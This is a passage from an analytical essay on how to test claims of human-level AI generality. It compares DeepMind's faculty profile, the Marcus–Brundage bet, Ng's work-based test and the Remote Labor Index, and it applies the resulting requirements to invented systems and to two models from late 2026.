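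Testers should report the total cost, including failed runs and the time people spent supervising. An expensive system can still be intelligent, but readers need the cost to tell whether a result came from one good attempt or the best of 500.

Finally, someone other than the developer should run the test, and everyone should know the pass marks beforehand. A mediocre system with a 10 percent chance of passing any one test by luck has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests, and its developer could then announce only the passes. Even careful testers make changes after seeing results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. Such revisions may be corrections, but a pass mark is more credible if nobody can change it after seeing the scores.

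### DeepMind's protocol

The best existing plan for measuring generality is the one that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

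The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. This list gives more weight than Hendrycks and colleagues' list to learning, self-monitoring and dealing with people, which are closer to the weaknesses models show in ordinary work.

Testers give the system and a representative sample of adults the same broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and each should isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent group audits the tasks and the results.

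The result is a profile showing what percentage of the adults the system outperformed in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. One above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly anyone in the sample in every respect. They don't call any of these AGI, and they recommend scrutinizing even the third further, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

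These profiles are harder for people to achieve than they may sound. If the correlation between faculties is about 0.5, ten out of 11 adults in the sample would have the first profile. The profile is therefore more useful than requiring every faculty to be above the median, because it shows whether a system's weakest faculty is at an ordinary 40th percentile or an unusually low 2nd.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that including tools makes some results hard to interpret. A calculator helps a person get more sums right, but few of us would say it makes them more intelligent.

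Nobody seems to have published a full profile of a real system, and the paper's three profiles are hypothetical. One reason is that half of the faculties lacked good tests. When Google announced the protocol, it also launched a $200,000 Kaggle contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and planned to announce the winners on June 1. Prunty and colleagues published profiles of real models in August, but without a human sample.

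Even a complete profile would leave out much of what a demonstration needs, including whether the system can beat the best experts at anything and whether it can work for a month without supervision. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests don't replace trials in the setting where people will use a system.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made in December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

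| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

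A panel of judges will decide, with broad discretion to consult others and take months if necessary. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may tailor a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, because people also need to have seen films before they can write great screenplays. Ten tasks at that rate would allow 100 weeks of tailoring, nearly two years of one person's work. A system that needed all of it would rely mainly on people to adapt it to new tasks.

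The rule of eight has some odd consequences. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that does all six still needs two from the hardest group to win. Yet a system that can't follow either a film or a novel could win by doing everything else, because the rule doesn't require any particular basic ability.

It also shows how hard it is to judge success when the wording is applied to real results. GPT-6 Astra has translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which seems to match the last task. But after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage clarified that a system should succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only results that existing libraries contain or that it can trace back to them with limited reading. The proofs of famous conjectures might count as Nobel-caliber discoveries, though there is no Nobel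 Prize in mathematics and OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes work.

### Tests based on work

A more direct approach is to give a system a job. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposed a version of this in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* in January 2026. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do on an ordinary computer with internet access. For example, the system might train as a call-center operator, then take real calls and get continuing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. Because the judge invents the work, developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions.

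Ng's test covers learning on the job better than the others do, although it lasts only a few days. Success at one job also wouldn't show generality, so the testers would need many judges with very different jobs.

The Remote Labor Index already covers 23 fields, but each of its projects is a separate commission with a complete brief. EconoTimes (October 2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. The omission is surprising because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work.

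The table compares these tests with the requirements.

| Requirement | Burnell and colleagues | Marcus and Brundage | Remote Labor Index | Ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system and harness | Yes | Partly; tailoring allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Average and floor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unseen tasks | Yes | Partly; the list is public | Partly; projects reused | Yes |
| Experience counted | No, though learning is a faculty | Partly; tailoring capped | No | Partly; training is part of the test |
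| Described human sample | Yes | No | Partly; one professional per project | Partly; a skilled professional |
| Superhuman skill in the same system | No | Partly | No | No |
| Reliability over weeks | No | No | No | No; several days |
| Cost stated | No | Yes, a limit | Yes, a limit | No |
| Pass mark and outside testers | Testers only | Yes | Testers only | Yes |

None of them tests work that lasts weeks, which is the most expensive requirement to test. Together, DeepMind's profile, open research problems and longer versions of Ng's jobs would cover nearly all the other requirements.

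### A scorecard for three invented systems

Imagine that an outside group runs such a combination on three systems. The first is a brilliant specialist, the second is an even generalist, and the third has both properties. The group has published these pass marks beforehand:

- Across DeepMind's ten faculties, the system averages at least the 50th percentile and has none below the 15th. All the tasks are new.
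- It learns a set of unfamiliar tasks with no more practice than the median adult needs.
- It solves more of 20 open research problems than a panel of leading experts can in a year. The experts solve two.
- In 60 four-week placements in ordinary offices, it satisfies the employer at least as often as newly hired people do. The new hires succeed in 48 of their 60.

Cost has no pass mark, but the group has to report it.

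| Measure | Pass mark | Specialist | Generalist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 50 | 66 | 55 | 65 |
| Weakest faculty, percentile | 15 | 3 | 55 | 30 |
| Practice needed, compared with the median adult | 1 | 40 times | 0.9 times | 0.8 times |
| Open problems solved, of 20 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Successful placements, of 60 | 48 | 4 | 51 | 50 |
| Cost per successful placement | Report only | $45,000 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
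| **Result** | | Superhuman skill only | Human-level generality only | Both |

The specialist has the highest average. Six of its faculties are at the 95th percentile and two are at the 40th, but metacognition is at the 8th and learning is at the 3rd. The system with both properties has seven faculties at the 80th percentile and three at the 30th, so its average is almost as high. The specialist fails nearly every placement because it is so weak in metacognition and learning.

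The specialist system costs only $3,000 per placement, but it has the highest cost per success, because its $180,000 total produced only four successes, at $45,000 each. The system with both skill and generality costs $6,000 per placement and succeeds in 50 of 60, which comes to $7,200 per success. If a new hire costs $5,000 per placement, people cost $6,250 per success, so an employer would still save money by hiring them. The system with both has demonstrated what the group set out to test, but few offices would use it at that price.

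The placements are also the weakest part statistically. The system succeeded in 83 percent of them and people in 80 percent, but with 60 placements each, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. A system that was actually ten points worse than people could pass by luck. To reduce the margin to five points, the group would need roughly 460 placements each for the system and for people.

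That study would be large but possible. At $5,000 each, 460 human placements would cost $2.3 million. Copies of the system could do their placements at the same time, so the comparison would take about a month once it was set up. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof alone. Recruiting several hundred employers would probably be harder than paying for the study.

### Applying the requirements to two current models

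OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the strongest public models at the end of 2026. In the table, "met" means published evidence satisfies a requirement, "unmet" means the evidence falls short or doesn't have the required form, and "untested" means there is no direct evidence.

| Requirement | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One system and harness | Unmet; results come from several set-ups | Unmet; results come from several set-ups |
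| Average and floor | Untested | Untested |
| Unseen tasks | Met for grid games only | Met for grid games only |
| Experience counted | Met for grid games only | Met for grid games only |
| Described human sample | Met for grid games only | Met for grid games only |
| Superhuman skill in the same system | Untested | Skill probably met; same system untested |
| Reliability over weeks | Unmet; below Epoch's standard on single tasks | Unmet; finished about 70 percent of simulated days |
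| Cost stated | Unmet; no total for a broad set of tasks | Unmet; no total for a broad set of tasks |
| Pass mark and outside testers | Unmet; outside testers but no pass mark | Unmet; outside testers but no pass mark |

The three entries for grid games are based on ARC-AGI-3, where both models scored above 97 percent in the harness that preserves their reasoning. Its games were private, the score depended on the number of actions, and the baseline came from members of the public. ARC Prize therefore met three requirements at once, but only for one kind of task. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Information Age reports a similar view from Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, who said that the benchmark measures one part of AGI and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

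GPT-6.2 Astra's skill counts as untested under the rule against pooling results from different models, because OpenAI's famous proofs came from internal models and much of the other evidence comes from the older GPT-6 Astra. That verdict is odd, since it would be very surprising if the newer model couldn't solve open problems that its predecessor could. Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is good evidence of superhuman skill, though we don't know how hard the best physicists had tried to solve them.

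The conclusion about reliability would be much harder to overturn with more documentation. Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on single office tasks, so there is little reason to expect either to satisfy employers for a month. The models might do better on a more forgiving test that allowed questions and feedback, which OpenAI and Anthropic could fund.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns the floor, because nobody has measured either model against adults in all ten faculties. If learning includes keeping a skill for weeks, both models probably score very low in that faculty, unless their notes make up for their fixed weights. If learning means picking up the rules of a new game in an afternoon, they may score above most people.

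### Moving the goalposts

Someone could object that demands like these are a way to avoid ever conceding that a model has human-level generality. Musser recounts how people in the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, such as programs that won at chess and Go. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

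Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for helping to develop one definition of AGI, the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and then switching to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is fair about some tests. Hardly anyone could write a prize-winning novel, let alone a prize-winning screenplay as well, so a system that failed those tasks could still be as general as any human.

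Giving the same test to people is one way to detect an unfair standard. With the average and floor suggested here, a large share of ordinary adults would pass the test of generality. They would fail the test of superhuman skill, but a company has to pass that test only if it goes beyond claiming AGI and says its system has both.

Publishing the pass marks in advance makes it harder for both critics and companies to change the requirements after seeing the results. Skeptics could fairly be criticized for adding a tenth requirement after a system had passed everything, and so could a company that decided office work had never been part of AGI after its system failed at it.

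Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that early language models were general in a loose sense, since they would attempt almost any task, which no chess engine does. But the models did most tasks worse than a competent person, so they had not reached human-level generality.

### Economic effects without a floor

Another objection is that a floor doesn't matter much in practice. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" and argues that an AI can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfies every philosopher's definition. This is right, because teachers have to decide this year what homework is for, and the answer depends on whether a model can write the essay, regardless of its metacognition score.

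Labor markets may also change before anyone demonstrates human-level generality. Huxiu reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than expected. In a European Central Bank survey, however, companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. The net effect is uncertain, but the systems producing it clearly lack human-level generality.

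A floor does matter for one economic question, whether AI can take over whole jobs. If a system does 90 percent of a job instantly, one person can do the work of ten by handling the rest. The employer still needs that person until the system can do the whole job, and the last 10 percent will often depend on whatever the system is worst at. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore the floor when estimating next year's productivity, but not when predicting that AI will replace nearly all office workers.

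### Passing tests and having abilities

Some critics would remain unconvinced even by a system that passed every test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who have recently claimed AGI has arrived confuse good benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, and that statistical approximation is not the same as general intelligence.

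A test score supports conclusions about tasks like those in the test. The 15-puzzle model, for example, could solve boards like those in its training data but not boards that were nearly finished. Testers can look for such gaps by drawing tasks from the places where people will use a system and by including cases that seem too easy to test. If a system keeps succeeding on new tasks in hundreds of unrelated offices, it has the flexibility that Quattrociocchi and colleagues say is missing, at least for office work.

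The second part depends on what "intelligence" means. No behavioral test can rule out Block's lookup-table machine in principle, although nobody could build one. So someone could still argue that a system works too differently from a human mind to be called intelligent, while agreeing that it can do the job. An employer, a school or a government would mostly need to know whether it can do the job.
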